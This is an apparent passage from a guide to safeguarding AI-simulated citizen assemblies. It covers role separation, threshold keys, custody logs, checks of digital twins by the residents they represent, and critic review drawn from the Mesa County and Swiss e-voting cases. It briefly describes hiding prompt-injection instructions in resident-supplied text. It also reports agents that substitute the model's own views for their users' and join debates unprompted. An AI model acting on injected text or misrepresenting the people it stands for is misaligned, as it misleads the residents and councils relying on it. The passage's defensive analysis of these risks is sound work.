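| Counting | The town's auditor | Framing, release |
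| Release of results | Five trustees | Execution, counting |

Prompts and execution are the most dangerous pair for one party to control, because that party can privately adjust the wording until the plan passes. A party that controls execution and release can easily run the simulation with many random seeds and publish only the result it prefers. Someone who controls both counting and release can look at the votes before deciding whether abstentions count.

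Seven separate bodies would be far too many for a simulation about a town's water tariff. Three would prevent the worst combinations of roles: a design group with members from both sides, a computing centre that runs the sealed files, and trustees who release the results. Even then, a prompt writer can still try out the simulation privately beforehand on a downloaded model.

Dividing access also can't stop manipulation through text that people are supposed to supply, as *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) points out. If residents write the life stories for their own digital twins, one of them could hide an instruction to the model in the text.

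### How an insider defeated the safeguards in Mesa County

In 2021, Mesa County, Colorado, had many of these safeguards on paper. According to *Petitioners' Joint Opening Brief* (Griswold and Hess, 2021), the state kept the passwords to the voting machines' basic settings while the county kept the machines. Cameras normally watched the equipment, and state rules required an unbroken custody record for every device. The brief is one side's account, from a lawsuit by Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, and a local voter against the county clerk, Tina Peters.

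*People v. Peters* (Tow, 2026) sets out the trial evidence of how Peters got round the safeguards during a software update. She told her staff that an outsider, Gerald Wood, was a new employee. On her orders, her deputy got Wood a badge and had the cameras turned off. Conan Hayes then used the badge to enter, posed as Wood, and copied the election server before and after the update. Peters secretly filmed the update on her phone. Images showing the passwords later appeared online, so keeping the passwords and the machines in different hands no longer gave any protection.

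Several people had to cooperate for this to work, but their approvals were not independent because they depended on Peters's word. Some reported to her, and others believed what her office told them. The county employee who set up Wood's computer account and the state employee who installed the software both testified that they would have refused if they had known the truth.

The entry log was also misleading. In 2021, Griswold and Hess named Wood as the man in the building because the log showed his badge, but evidence at trial indicated that Hayes had been carrying it. Workers had also sealed several components one or two days late. In *Election Order 2021-03* (2021), Colorado Secretary of State Griswold found that the gap in the video made it impossible to confirm custody. The state withdrew 41 pieces of equipment because it couldn't rule out tampering, and the county had to replace them.

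A council could adopt the same rule and reject a simulation whose custody record has a gap, without proving that anyone cheated. Files are easier to verify after a gap than machines, because a matching hash shows that nobody changed them. But a hash can't show whether somebody copied the profiles and tested them in private.

Before the update, Mesa County asked the state to let members of the public in. The state refused, partly on security grounds, and suggested letting people watch the camera footage afterwards. The refusal is a reason to give suspicious insiders a lawful way to inspect a system, though it doesn't excuse turning off the cameras.

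A jury convicted Peters on seven of ten counts. In April 2026 the appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence, because the trial judge had partly punished her for her speech. Colorado has since commuted her sentence, and Slevin (2026) reports in *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again* that she could return to election work. A council needs its own rules to keep someone who has broken custody away from the next simulation, because it shouldn't count on the courts to do so.

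### How any three of five trustees can hold a key

Threshold control protects a step with a cryptographic key that no single person holds. Using the key requires any $t$ of $n$ trustees to act together.

One method, called secret sharing, needs only school algebra. To protect a secret number $S$, software picks random numbers $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ and forms

$$f(x) = S + a_1x + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1}$$

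Trustee $i$ receives the value $f(i)$ as a share. In a 3-of-5 scheme with the secret 7, the software might pick $f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$, which gives the five trustees 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points determine the curve, and the curve gives the secret at $x=0$. The holders of the first three shares can calculate $3 \times 12 - 3 \times 21 + 34 = 7$. Two points aren't enough, because every possible secret fits some curve through both. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, so even the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

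Putting the shares together creates a complete key, which somebody could copy. Better systems never assemble the key. Each trustee uses their own share to produce a partial signature or a partial decryption, and software combines these partial results.

In the invented water assembly, the keys would protect three things.

The *profile data* stay encrypted except inside the computer that runs the simulation. This protects the privacy of the people represented and makes rehearsal harder, because anyone can download a model but not these 100 profiles. Encryption does less to prevent rehearsal if made-up profiles based on census data would produce nearly the same vote.

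The computer starts a run only if enough trustees have signed the order for it. The order specifies the run number, the public seed and the hash of the design, so the computing centre can't reuse it for a different run.

For the *release of results*, the computer encrypts the votes as soon as the runs finish, and the trustees decrypt all of them at once, so nobody can see the result before deciding whether to publish it.

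### Too few trustees or too many

A low threshold makes it easier for corrupt trustees to take control, while a high one makes it easier for absent trustees to bring everything to a halt. If each trustee is corrupt with probability $c$ and unavailable with probability $u$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{captured}) = \sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}c^k(1-c)^{n-k}$$

$$P(\text{blocked}) = \sum_{k=n-t+1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}u^k(1-u)^{n-k}$$

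In the table, each trustee has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of being absent. Corrupt trustees can also refuse to act. The last column includes this, so each trustee there fails to cooperate with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.95$, or 14.5%.

| Trustees needed | Captured | Blocked by absence | Blocked by absence or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
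| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% | 15.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% | 54.3% |

A 3-of-5 rule is much safer than a single trustee in both respects. Requiring all five trustees to approve makes capture almost impossible, but absent trustees alone would block nearly a quarter of attempts, and any one trustee could veto a simulation they disliked.

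The council can set a different threshold for each key. Nobody can take back leaked profiles, so four trustees should have to agree to unlock them. Three could start a run. Two should be enough to release the results, because by then the main danger is that someone will withhold them.

### The cryptologists who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 election on Helios, an online voting system. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. On 21 November, the association told its members that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part, so nobody could decrypt the result (IACR, 2025). It cancelled the election and began another that day with the same candidates.

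The association called the loss an honest mistake. Members could check the cause of the failure themselves, because the election's public page showed that two trustees had delivered their parts and one hadn't. The association promised a written procedure for trustees and a change to a 2-of-3 rule. By the table's figures, this change cuts the risk of a blocked election from 14% to under 1% but raises the risk of capture from 0.1% to 2.8%. Under the new rule, capture would mean that two trustees could secretly read how members had voted.

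Nobody had seen the first result, so rerunning the election didn't give anyone a chance to avoid an outcome they disliked. The electorate differed slightly, though, because members who had opted out of Helios's emails had to opt back in before they could vote.

Starting again would be far more tempting in a simulation, where a new run costs almost nothing. If a trustee in the invented water assembly could see 46 yes votes and then pretend to lose a key, the supporters would get another attempt. To prevent this, the computer should encrypt the results before anyone reads them, and any replacement run should reuse the same design and seed, as it would after a crash.

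### Why a common appointing body is dangerous

The table also assumes that each trustee's corruption is independent of the others', which is hard to believe if the same people choose them all.

The cryptologists' trustees were the three members of the election committee, which the association's president was setting up in June 2025, according to IACR's board minutes. The September minutes list one of them as a sitting director. When he resigned as trustee, the president took his place, although the president's own term was expiring at that election, according to IACR's call for nominations. This may be harmless in a professional society whose members mostly trust one another, but it would be a poor model for a council fighting over a tariff.

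Suppose there is a 5% chance that the appointing body picks five people who will do whatever it wants. Otherwise, each trustee independently has about a 5.3% chance of being corrupt. Each trustee's overall chance of being corrupt is still 10%, but the risk of capture under a 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Under a 5-of-5 rule, it rises from 0.001% to 5%. Adding more trustees wouldn't bring the risk below 5%, because the same body would choose them too.

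Absences can also come together. Five trustees who all keep their keys with one storage company could lose access on the same afternoon.

### The key ceremony and the custody log

A key ceremony is a meeting at which the trustees create their keys in front of witnesses. For the invented water assembly, it could go as follows.

1. Observers check the hash of the key software against the published one and watch a technician install it on new devices.
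2. Each trustee creates their own share, then makes a backup, seals it in an envelope and gives it to a notary.
3. The trustees encrypt a test file. Trustees A, B, C and D open it, and then B, C, D and E do the same, which tests every share under the 4-of-5 rule.
4. The trustees repeat the test with the keys for starting runs and releasing results.
5. Everyone present signs the minutes, and the council publishes the video.

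The trustees should repeat the tests just before the runs. If a trustee has lost a share by then, the group can make new keys before there are any results to lose.

The custody log starts at the ceremony. The table shows what it might contain.

| Time | Entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | Five trustees create and test their keys | A share that doesn't work |
| Monday, 11:20 | The design group seals the design and the encrypted profiles; the log gives both hashes | A later change to either file |
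| Tuesday, 18:00 | Residents roll dice at the council meeting; the log gives the number | A seed that the operator chose |
| Tuesday, 18:30 | Trustees A, B, C and E unlock the profiles and sign the order for runs 1 to 100 | A run that nobody approved |
| Tuesday, 18:40 | The computing centre starts run 1, with two named technicians in the room | An unexplained delay after approval |
| Tuesday, 21:15 | Run 63 crashes and restarts with the same seed | A run that somebody dropped |
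| Wednesday, 02:05 | Run 100 ends; the computer encrypts all the results, and the log gives their hash | Votes that changed before release |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | Trustees B and D open the results, and all 100 totals go online | A partial release |
| Friday, 09:00 | Four trustees unlock the profiles for two auditors in a secure room | Who could have copied them |
| A month later | Trustee E leaves; the others create new keys, re-encrypt the profiles and destroy the old copies | Access that should have ended |

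Some details of the log follow from what went wrong in Mesa County. Someone should check each visitor's identity in person, because a visitor could be using another person's badge. Staff should record each event as it happens, and someone outside the computing centre should own the cameras. The log should also include requests that the trustees rejected. Hardware attestation can help confirm that the computer loaded the approved files, but it can't identify who was at the computer.

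### Let rivals run their own simulations

Shared control makes a single result hard to fake, but all five trustees can overlook the same flaw in the design. Alternatively, rival operators can run separate simulations. They don't have to trust each other or agree on anything, and none can veto another's work. But each can steer its own result, and the council has to make sense of conflicting results.

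Suppose the supporters of the invented water plan, its opponents and a university each design a simulation. Each publishes a commitment to its results before any of them reveals a figure, so that none can adjust its result after seeing the others. They then exchange designs and run each one 100 times on all three computers. The table shows the average support.

| Design | On the supporters' computer | On the opponents' computer | On the university's computer |
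|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Opponents' | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| University's | 53% | 48% | 48% |

The supporters' and opponents' designs each give nearly the same answer wherever they run, so the gap between their answers comes from the designs, which people can debate openly. But the 53% leaves a five-point gap between two averages of 100 runs. That is much larger than chance would normally produce, which suggests that the supporters' computer didn't run the university's design as written.

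As with models from rival companies, one exaggerated result would move the median less than the average. With one operator on each side, though, the median would nearly always be the university's figure, so the university would effectively decide the result alone. Both sides would then have good reason to fight over who is the neutral operator.

The council should publish all three figures and announce a majority only if all three show the same one. The most persuasive result would be one that goes against an operator's interest, such as 54% support in the opponents' own simulation. It would be good evidence that nobody had steered the vote towards the plan, although models from rival developers can still share errors. An operator that dislikes its result may try to withdraw, so the trustees should hold all three sets of results and release them together.

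Running three full operations costs much more than running one, mostly because of staff time. A cheaper compromise is to have rivals write separate designs and run them all on one computer that the trustees control. This shows how much the designs' results differ, but it removes the check that exposed the 53%.

### What a trustee's signature means

Trustees can verify that the computing centre used the briefing file they approved, but not that the briefing was fair. Even if five honest trustees seal the file, check every hash and release the votes with a perfect custody log, the briefing may still be slanted. Having a judge or a professor among the trustees may even make it look more respectable than it deserves. The trustees should therefore sign only a narrow statement, for instance that the file matches the one the council adopted on 2 March. Outside critics should judge the briefing,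 because that requires different skills.

Even so, the choice of trustees affects who sees the file before the runs and who can raise an objection. No single body should appoint the $t$ trustees needed to act alone or the $n-t+1$ needed to block the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule both numbers are three, so a body could safely appoint two. But the water assembly lets any two trustees release results or keep the profiles locked, so five different bodies should appoint one trustee each. These could be the council's majority, its opposition, a court, a university and an association of the households that would pay most.

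If the council insists on choosing all five trustees, the voting method affects whether opponents of the plan get a seat. If each seat is filled by a separate vote, seven supporters on a council of 13 could fill all five. If each councillor instead has one vote and the top five candidates win, any three opponents can be sure of filling a seat by voting together. The supporters might still fill the other four, so this method lets the minority see what the trustees do but doesn't make the trustees independent.

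Some minorities have nobody on the council. If five seats were filled by a lottery among residents, a group that makes up 10% of the town would have only a 41% chance of getting at least one. The council could instead reserve a seat for people who would lose heavily under the plan, and let their own organisations fill it. Groups could qualify for the seat through a public petition with a fixed number of signatures, which would make it harder for the council to leave out an inconvenient group.

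A trustee in the minority can be outvoted on starting a run, but a general veto would bring back the deadlocks of the 5-of-5 rule. It is better to let every trustee read the whole design before it is sealed, publish an objection alongside the result, and postpone the runs once for two weeks, which is long enough to bring in a critic. The right to postpone has to end when the runs begin, or a trustee could use it to delay a result they expect to dislike.

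The rules should also require each appointing body to name a substitute before the key ceremony, so that a council can avoid a dispute over replacements like the one in Mesa County. There, Griswold appointed a former county clerk to supervise elections, with a three-person committee to advise her. The county commissioners separately chose a former secretary of state to run the next election. Six weeks before the vote, Griswold was still asking a court to confirm the arrangement.

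## Let the people represented check their simulated counterparts

Trustees can confirm that the computing centre used the approved profiles, but they can't tell whether a profile accurately represents the person behind it. If a simulated mother of four welcomes the water charge, the real mother is the best judge of whether she would have said so. Asking her can expose both steering and honest error, but this check only works for profiles based on real people.

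### Whether there is anyone to ask

Some simulated citizens are each based on an interview with one person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. To simulate a participant, they gave a model the interview transcript in its prompt (about 6,500 words on average) and told it to imitate that person. The participants knew about the simulations and could compare the simulated answers with their own.

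An operator can also build an agent from data that someone supplied for another purpose. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a prompt that combines a survey participant's demographics and earlier answers with an instruction to respond "as this specific person would". An operator could do this with only the survey file, without contacting the participant. Jang and colleagues built their reactor citizens from 2017 poll records. People whose data is used this way could check their agents only if someone tells them the agents exist.

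An agent that represents a demographic type, such as a 45-year-old renter with a degree, has no single counterpart who can check it. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographics, it matched 60.4% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone would have matched 59.3%. Such an agent reveals very little about any particular renter, and a renter who disagrees with it hasn't shown that it is wrong.

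An operator with only a few facts about a resident might fill the gaps with what similar people tend to think, which can blur the boundary between simulating her and simulating people like her. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards should depend on how the operator uses a model, regardless of what the operator calls it. If the operator presents the result as this resident's view, she should be able to check it.

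### What a faithful representative would do

A resident needs to know what she is checking for. Her agent doesn't have to use her words, but it should have the same effect on the decision as she would. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, turn this idea into a formal target. In slightly simplified notation, they measure the distance between a real group and its simulated version as

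$$D = \max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the real people behave, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the group behaves once agents replace some or all of them. The decision procedure $\tau$ turns that behaviour into an outcome $\omega$, with probabilities given by $f$. $Q(\omega)$ is what the outcome is worth to each participant, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two expected values. The maximum is the worst case among the procedures and valuations the researchers consider. A perfect set of representatives has $D = 0$.

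Jarrett and colleagues tested simulated counterparts on groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, a language model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers used models to simulate only the criticisms. They fine-tuned these models on data from 1,828 participants and tested them on 462 others. Another model estimated that participants would have liked the revised statements clearly less when ordinary models wrote the criticisms, but that criticisms from the fine-tuned models did little or no harm. Nobody went back to ask the participants themselves, although the researchers acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling an agent representative.

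A group can also meet this target while some of its members have good reason to complain, so checking the outcome doesn't replace checking with individuals. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the model that wrote the consensus tended to disregard unusual criticisms. An agent that silenced a lone dissenter might therefore still meet the target. In the invented water assembly, if one simulated citizen wrongly votes yes and another wrongly votes no, support stays at 48% even though both residents are misrepresented.

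### Habermolt, where users can correct their agents

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a working attempt to let people supervise their agents. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on political, social and ethical questions for their users. A user's agent first interviews her by chat about her values and saves what seems important in a text file, which serves as its memory. When the agent joins a deliberation, it uses this memory to write an opinion of two to four sentences. It can also propose a consensus statement, and it ranks all the proposed statements. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. This voting rule compares statements in pairs and picks the one that beats every other, if there is one.

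The user can send her agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews her on the topic first. Otherwise, it joins deliberations by itself on a timer if the model judges that the memory contains enough to represent her. She may not know at the time that it has joined.

The person represented can edit her agent's memory, opinion and ranking, and any statement it proposed. She can also ask the agent to rewrite an opinion, or withdraw it. The site recalculates the winning statement after every edit. A weekly email shows her one of the agent's recent actions, with a link for correcting it. A language model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent her, based on the memory. The email could therefore catch an opinion that contradicts the memory, but not a mistake in the memory itself.

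As of the May 2026 report, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote without their users were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means practically identical, the mean similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 without the user and 0.649 after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike (0.747), which suggests that the sameness isn't specific to one model.

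Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users actually agree. But the pattern is what one would expect if the model used its own position for people it knew too little about.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but the lack of revisions doesn't show that they had checked their opinions.

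In only 12 recorded exchanges did users tell their agents what was wrong with an opinion, and in nine of these they saved a new version. Some softened a claim, for instance by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The site's instructions may have caused some of these problems, since they forbid the agent to hedge or to use words such as "however". Rewriting didn't always help. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but reached the same conclusion, and the user gave up.

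A correction usually updates the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but the site doesn't apply it to what the agent has already submitted elsewhere. An active agent could leave the same mistake in dozens of deliberations. The site also doesn't record whether a user is correcting her agent or has changed her mind. A council would need to know which, because only a correction is evidence of a fault in the simulation.

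Continuous editing works for a website whose deliberations can stay open indefinitely, but it would undermine a sealed design. If supporters of the invented water plan corrected their simulated citizens more diligently than opponents did, or edited them after seeing the votes, the vote total would shift towards the plan. Residents should therefore correct their profiles before the operator seals the design. The report should include any later corrections next to the original result.

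### The rules for 1,052 simulated Americans

Park and colleagues worried instead that someone might misuse detailed portraits of real people. They spent over six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that other researchers might get access to the agents for strictly academic purposes, and that complete anonymity was hard to achieve even with names replaced. Participants can withdraw at any time. The researchers promised to honour data removal requests for 25 years, as far as they can, and to tell participants if advances in AI significantly affect their privacy.

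Under the original plan, anyone could see combined answers to fixed questions, but individual answers to new questions would be restricted. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reported that researchers would have to apply for access, and that a log of every agent's use would let participants see what their agents were doing.

The code and combined results are public for the revised version of the study, which uses a 2026 model. Academic researchers can apply for participants' de-identified survey answers and the simulated answers to the same surveys. The team hasn't publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and it rules out commercial use. That promise matters more now than in 2024, because three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that simulates human behaviour.

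These rules protect participants well against strangers, but a council would need more. A participant could learn from a log that somebody had asked her agent about water prices. She would also need to see the answer to catch any misrepresentation, and have somewhere to dispute it.

### What European law gives a represented person

Joon Sung Park told Stanford HAI that an agent, like genetic data, should belong to the person it portrays. Bonagiri and colleagues think ownership is the wrong approach and prefer enforceable rights. Rights are probably safer, since an owner can be pressured to sell.

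The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides several relevant rights. The table applies the main ones to a resident with a digital twin in the invented water assembly.

| Right | What the resident could ask for | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Her profile and probably her twin's speeches | She has to know that the twin exists |
| Correction | A change to a wrong age or income | A forecast of her vote is hard to call accurate or inaccurate |
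| Erasure | Deletion of her profile | The published total stays as it was |
| Objection | An end to the simulation of her | It depends on the operator's legal basis, and the operator may have overriding grounds |
| Limits on automated decisions | Human review of a decision made about her by software alone | Councillors set the tariff, and it applies to everyone |

Operators that obtain personal data from someone other than the people it describes normally have to inform those people. But they are exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, especially in research, and countries can also restrict several of those people's other rights for research.

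The GDPR gives the resident no express right to approve a speech before it appears in her name, or to have the debate rerun after she corrects her profile. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that existing rules mostly govern data, decisions and actions, but a model can do harm as soon as people trust its account of what someone thinks. If councillors read that a large family accepts the charge, they may stop asking large families. The law also gives no rights to people whom the operator simulates only as a type, because the data don't identify anyone.

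A council can use its contract with the operator to fill some of these gaps. It could require the operator to notify every represented person, show them their profile and their twin's speeches, publish their objections, and leave out anyone who refuses. The report should state how many refused, since those who refuse may share views.

### How many residents to ask

Auditors don't need to contact everyone. If 5% of agents misrepresent their person and each check reveals the truth, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same arithmetic as in a ballot audit. In an assembly of 100 agents with five that misrepresent their person, 45 checks give about the same chance, because the auditors never draw the same resident twice.

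In practice some people won't answer, and others won't notice a mistake. If a share $q$ of agents misrepresent their person, a share $r$ of invited people reply, and those who reply notice a misrepresentation with probability $d$, the chance that $n$ invitations produce at least one complaint is

$$1-(1-q\,r\,d)^n$$

The table gives the number of invitations needed for a 95% chance when 5% of the agents in a large simulated public are wrong.

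| Who replies | Misrepresentations they notice | Invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All | 59 |
| Everyone | Half | 119 |
| One in five | All | 299 |
| One in five | Half | 598 |
| Everyone | 7% | 855 |

Only 7% of voters noticed when a ballot-marking device changed one of their votes. Residents who write down their own answers before seeing their agents' answers could notice a mismatch much more often. They can also prove it, which those voters couldn't do, by producing an answer they sealed beforehand.

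The operator should publish a hash of all the agents' answers before the council draws the names of the residents to ask. If the operator knew the names in advance, it could take special care over those 59 agents and neglect the rest. Some voting devices must likewise commit to a vote before the voter decides whether to check it.

Paying people helps raise low response rates. Park and colleagues offered participants $30 to repeat their surveys after two weeks, and 72% of those who had finished the first round completed the second. The participants came from a commercial survey panel, so ordinary residents might be less willing. At $30 each, 59 checks would cost $1,770.

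Sending more invitations doesn't fix a sample in which only certain people reply. Auditors will overestimate misrepresentation if residents who feel misrepresented are keener to answer, and underestimate it if the people the model represents least accurately are also the busiest or the most distrustful of the council. Auditors should compare respondents with non-respondents, and follow up with a few randomly chosen non-respondents by telephone or in person.

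Finding one misrepresentation would rarely be surprising, because current simulations make mistakes far more than 5% of the time. The best version that Park and colleagues built without fine-tuning matched 72.8% of people's survey answers. At that rate, 59 checks would find about 16 mismatches. Participants gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so about 12 of the 59 residents might contradict their own earlier answers.

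The operator should therefore register in advance how many mismatches it will accept, and auditors should check whether the mismatches favour one side. If 13 of 16 mismatched agents favour the invented water plan when the residents they represent oppose it, the errors are lopsided. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 13 or more would favour the plan only about 1% of the time.

### Why people may approve a bad portrait

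People easily recognise themselves in a description that would fit almost anyone. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same vague personality sketch and presented it as each student's own. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Similarly, a resident may approve a speech that makes her sound thoughtful and well informed, even if she would never have made its argument.

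Auditors can test whether an agent resembles the resident it represents by showing her two speeches, one from her own agent and one from an agent that knows only her basic demographics, such as age and sex. If she can't pick out her own agent's speech, the agent hasn't captured anything particular to her. If 59 residents took the test and all of them guessed, about 30 would choose correctly, so 37 or more correct choices would be fairly good evidence that the agents resemble the residents. A resident might recognise her agent only from a detail such as her job, so auditors should remove such details from both speeches.

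People may also approve or reject a portrait because others are watching. A tenant, for example, may disown an accurate speech in which her agent criticises her landlord. If the council publishes each agent's vote and lists which residents reported a mismatch, anyone can work out how those residents would vote. Residents should therefore answer the auditors in private, and the auditors should publish only totals. The tiered access that protects profiles would protect these answers too. An opponent of the plan could also deny a view she holds in order to discredit the simulation. Having her write her answer before she sees the agent's would make this harder but not impossible.

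A resident can check her agent's facts and its position before the debate, but she cannot confirm a change of mind that the simulation predicts for her, because she never had the debate. If 20 agents in the invented water assembly switch sides during the discussion, the residents' confirmation of their agents' starting positions is no evidence that they would have switched too. Jarrett and colleagues could compare their agents with what people wrote because those people had gone through the same process.

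The auditors could give her the transcript and ask again. Her second answer would be some evidence, but reading other people's arguments isn't the same as having neighbours reply to hers. The agent's speeches may also influence her, especially if they are better expressed than her own thoughts. A report should therefore describe the starting positions as checked and the final votes as predictions.

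### Panels for people with no individual twin

When agents represent a demographic type, the council can ask a panel from that group, such as renters, to review them. No panel member can confirm that a single agent is accurate, because renters disagree with one another and a simulated renter who likes the plan isn't an error. The panel should read all the simulated renters' speeches together and look for stereotypes, missing concerns and speeches that are suspiciously alike. Members might notice, for example, that no simulated renter asks whether landlords will pass on the charge. Earlier research cited by Park and colleagues found that demographic simulations tend to match stereotypes better than they match individuals, and people from the group are well placed to spot those stereotypes.

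Such a panel needs to be larger than a typical focus group. If 10% of the town's renters hold a particular view, a random panel of 12 has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, while a panel of 29 has a 95% chance. Members should write down their own concerns before reading the speeches, because omissions can be hard to notice in a fluent transcript.

The operator shouldn't choose the members. A lottery among renters is fairer than asking a tenants' association, whose active members may have stronger opinions than most renters. But an association may know about problems that a randomly chosen renter has never had, so the council could hear from both and report their comments separately.

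Panel members may also reject an opinion that is common in their group, such as hostility to newcomers, just because it is unflattering. The auditors should therefore ask for evidence or an alternative rather than let the panel delete speeches. A panel of 29 renters cannot consent on behalf of thousands, so its approval means only that its members found no serious fault.

Most people also belong to several groups. Panels of renters, parents and disabled people may each approve their own part of the assembly even though no simulated citizen has the combination of costs faced by a disabled renter with three children. The council can't convene a panel for every combination, but it can invite people who expect to lose most from the plan to describe their situation, then check whether any simulated citizen shares it.

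## Appoint critics and settle what happens when they find a fault

Residents can point out what a simulation gets wrong about them, but few could find an error in the counting code or spend a month rerunning the assembly with a different briefing. Publishing the files doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. A critic needs the skill to understand the simulation, money for computing, enough time before the decision, and a reason to do the work. After helping to find several serious flaws in Switzerland's online voting system, Haines, Lewis and colleagues warned in *How not to prove your election outcome* that without legal support for open analysis of voting software, the only people with an incentive to look for flaws are those who would quietly exploit them.

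### What outsiders found in Swiss voting software

Swiss law required the source code for a new online voting system to be published, and allowed anyone to study it and write about it. Swiss Post released the code, written by the Spanish company Scytl, in February 2019. Four cantons (Swiss states) were already using an older version of the software. Hackers could also attack the new system from 25 February to 24 March. More than 3,000 took part, according to Swiss Post, but they found only 16 minor breaches of good practice.

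The serious flaws came from reading the code. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, studied how the system shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server that shuffles the votes has to prove that it passed on the same votes it received. The proof relies on commitments, which here use exponents instead of a hash. In simplified form, a server commits to a number $a$ by choosing a random number $r$ and publishing

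$$C = H^r G^a$$

where $H$ and $G$ are public values. This binds the server to $a$ only if it doesn't know the exponent $e$ for which $G = H^e$. But Scytl's software had each server generate the public values from random exponents, so a server that kept those exponents could work out $e$. It could then claim to have committed to a different number $b$ by replacing $r$ with $r + e(a-b)$. For example, if $e$ is 3, $r$ is 2 and $a$ is 5, the total exponent of $H$ is 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. The server can get the same total with 5 + 3 × 4, and so pretend that it had committed to 4.

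A dishonest server could use this trick to change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Lewis and colleagues published examples of such false proofs so that anyone could test them. Two other researchers found the flaw independently. Scytl's formal security proof for the system relied on the assumption that the shuffle was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, though they noted that a saboteur would choose one that looked like an accident.

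The Federal Chancellery, which authorises online voting, acknowledged in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the new system didn't meet the legal requirements. Later that month, researchers reported a flaw in the codes that let voters check whether the system had registered their votes correctly. This flaw also affected the older version, and Swiss Post withdrew that version from the 19 May vote. The Federal Chancellery (2019) had no indication that anyone had used the flaws to manipulate earlier votes. Public review stopped the new system before anyone voted on it, but the older one had been in use since 2016.

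The official terms of access could easily have delayed publication of these discoveries. According to Haines and colleagues, researchers who accepted the terms couldn't publish a flaw until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it. That was longer than the four-week hacking test, and as worded, each new message restarted the 45 days. Lewis and colleagues had downloaded an unofficial copy of the code without enrolling in the official test.

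### What Switzerland changed

The Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, which explains the rules in force since July 2022, acknowledges that earlier certifications had missed significant flaws. The cantons had commissioned those certifications themselves or through the system's operator. The Chancellery now commissions most examinations itself and must publish the results. Its examiners in 2021 included Rolf Haenni, one of the researchers who had independently found the flaw in the shuffle, according to the Swiss government's *Federal government launches examination of new e-voting system*.

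Anyone can now get the code without registering, and the Chancellery considers it reasonable to publish it about six months before use. The owner can still ask researchers to delay publishing a flaw, but only for a limited time. It can penalise them only for using the code commercially or in a live system. A permanent programme pays for useful reports. In 2025 a public hacking test offered rewards of up to 250,000 francs, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Kanton Luzern startet mit E-Voting*.

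Swiss e-voting trials resumed in three cantons in June 2023. SwissCommunity's *New e-voting trials for the votes of June 2023* (2023) describes the licences. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Swiss Post's latest test found no critical flaws and one high-risk issue, though this is the operator's own account.

People can make mistakes even when the code is good. In March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't open the electronic ballot box, and 2,048 votes went uncounted. A spokesman said in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* that staff had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none had worked. The canton said the problem was with its own access to the system, not Swiss Post's software. Critics of a simulation should therefore be able to watch the key ceremony and the runs as well as read the files.

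### Terms for the critics

The council in the invented water example could appoint critics on the following terms.

| Term | Entry for the invented water assembly |
|---|---|
| Selection | Supporters and opponents of the plan each name two critics; the operator names none |
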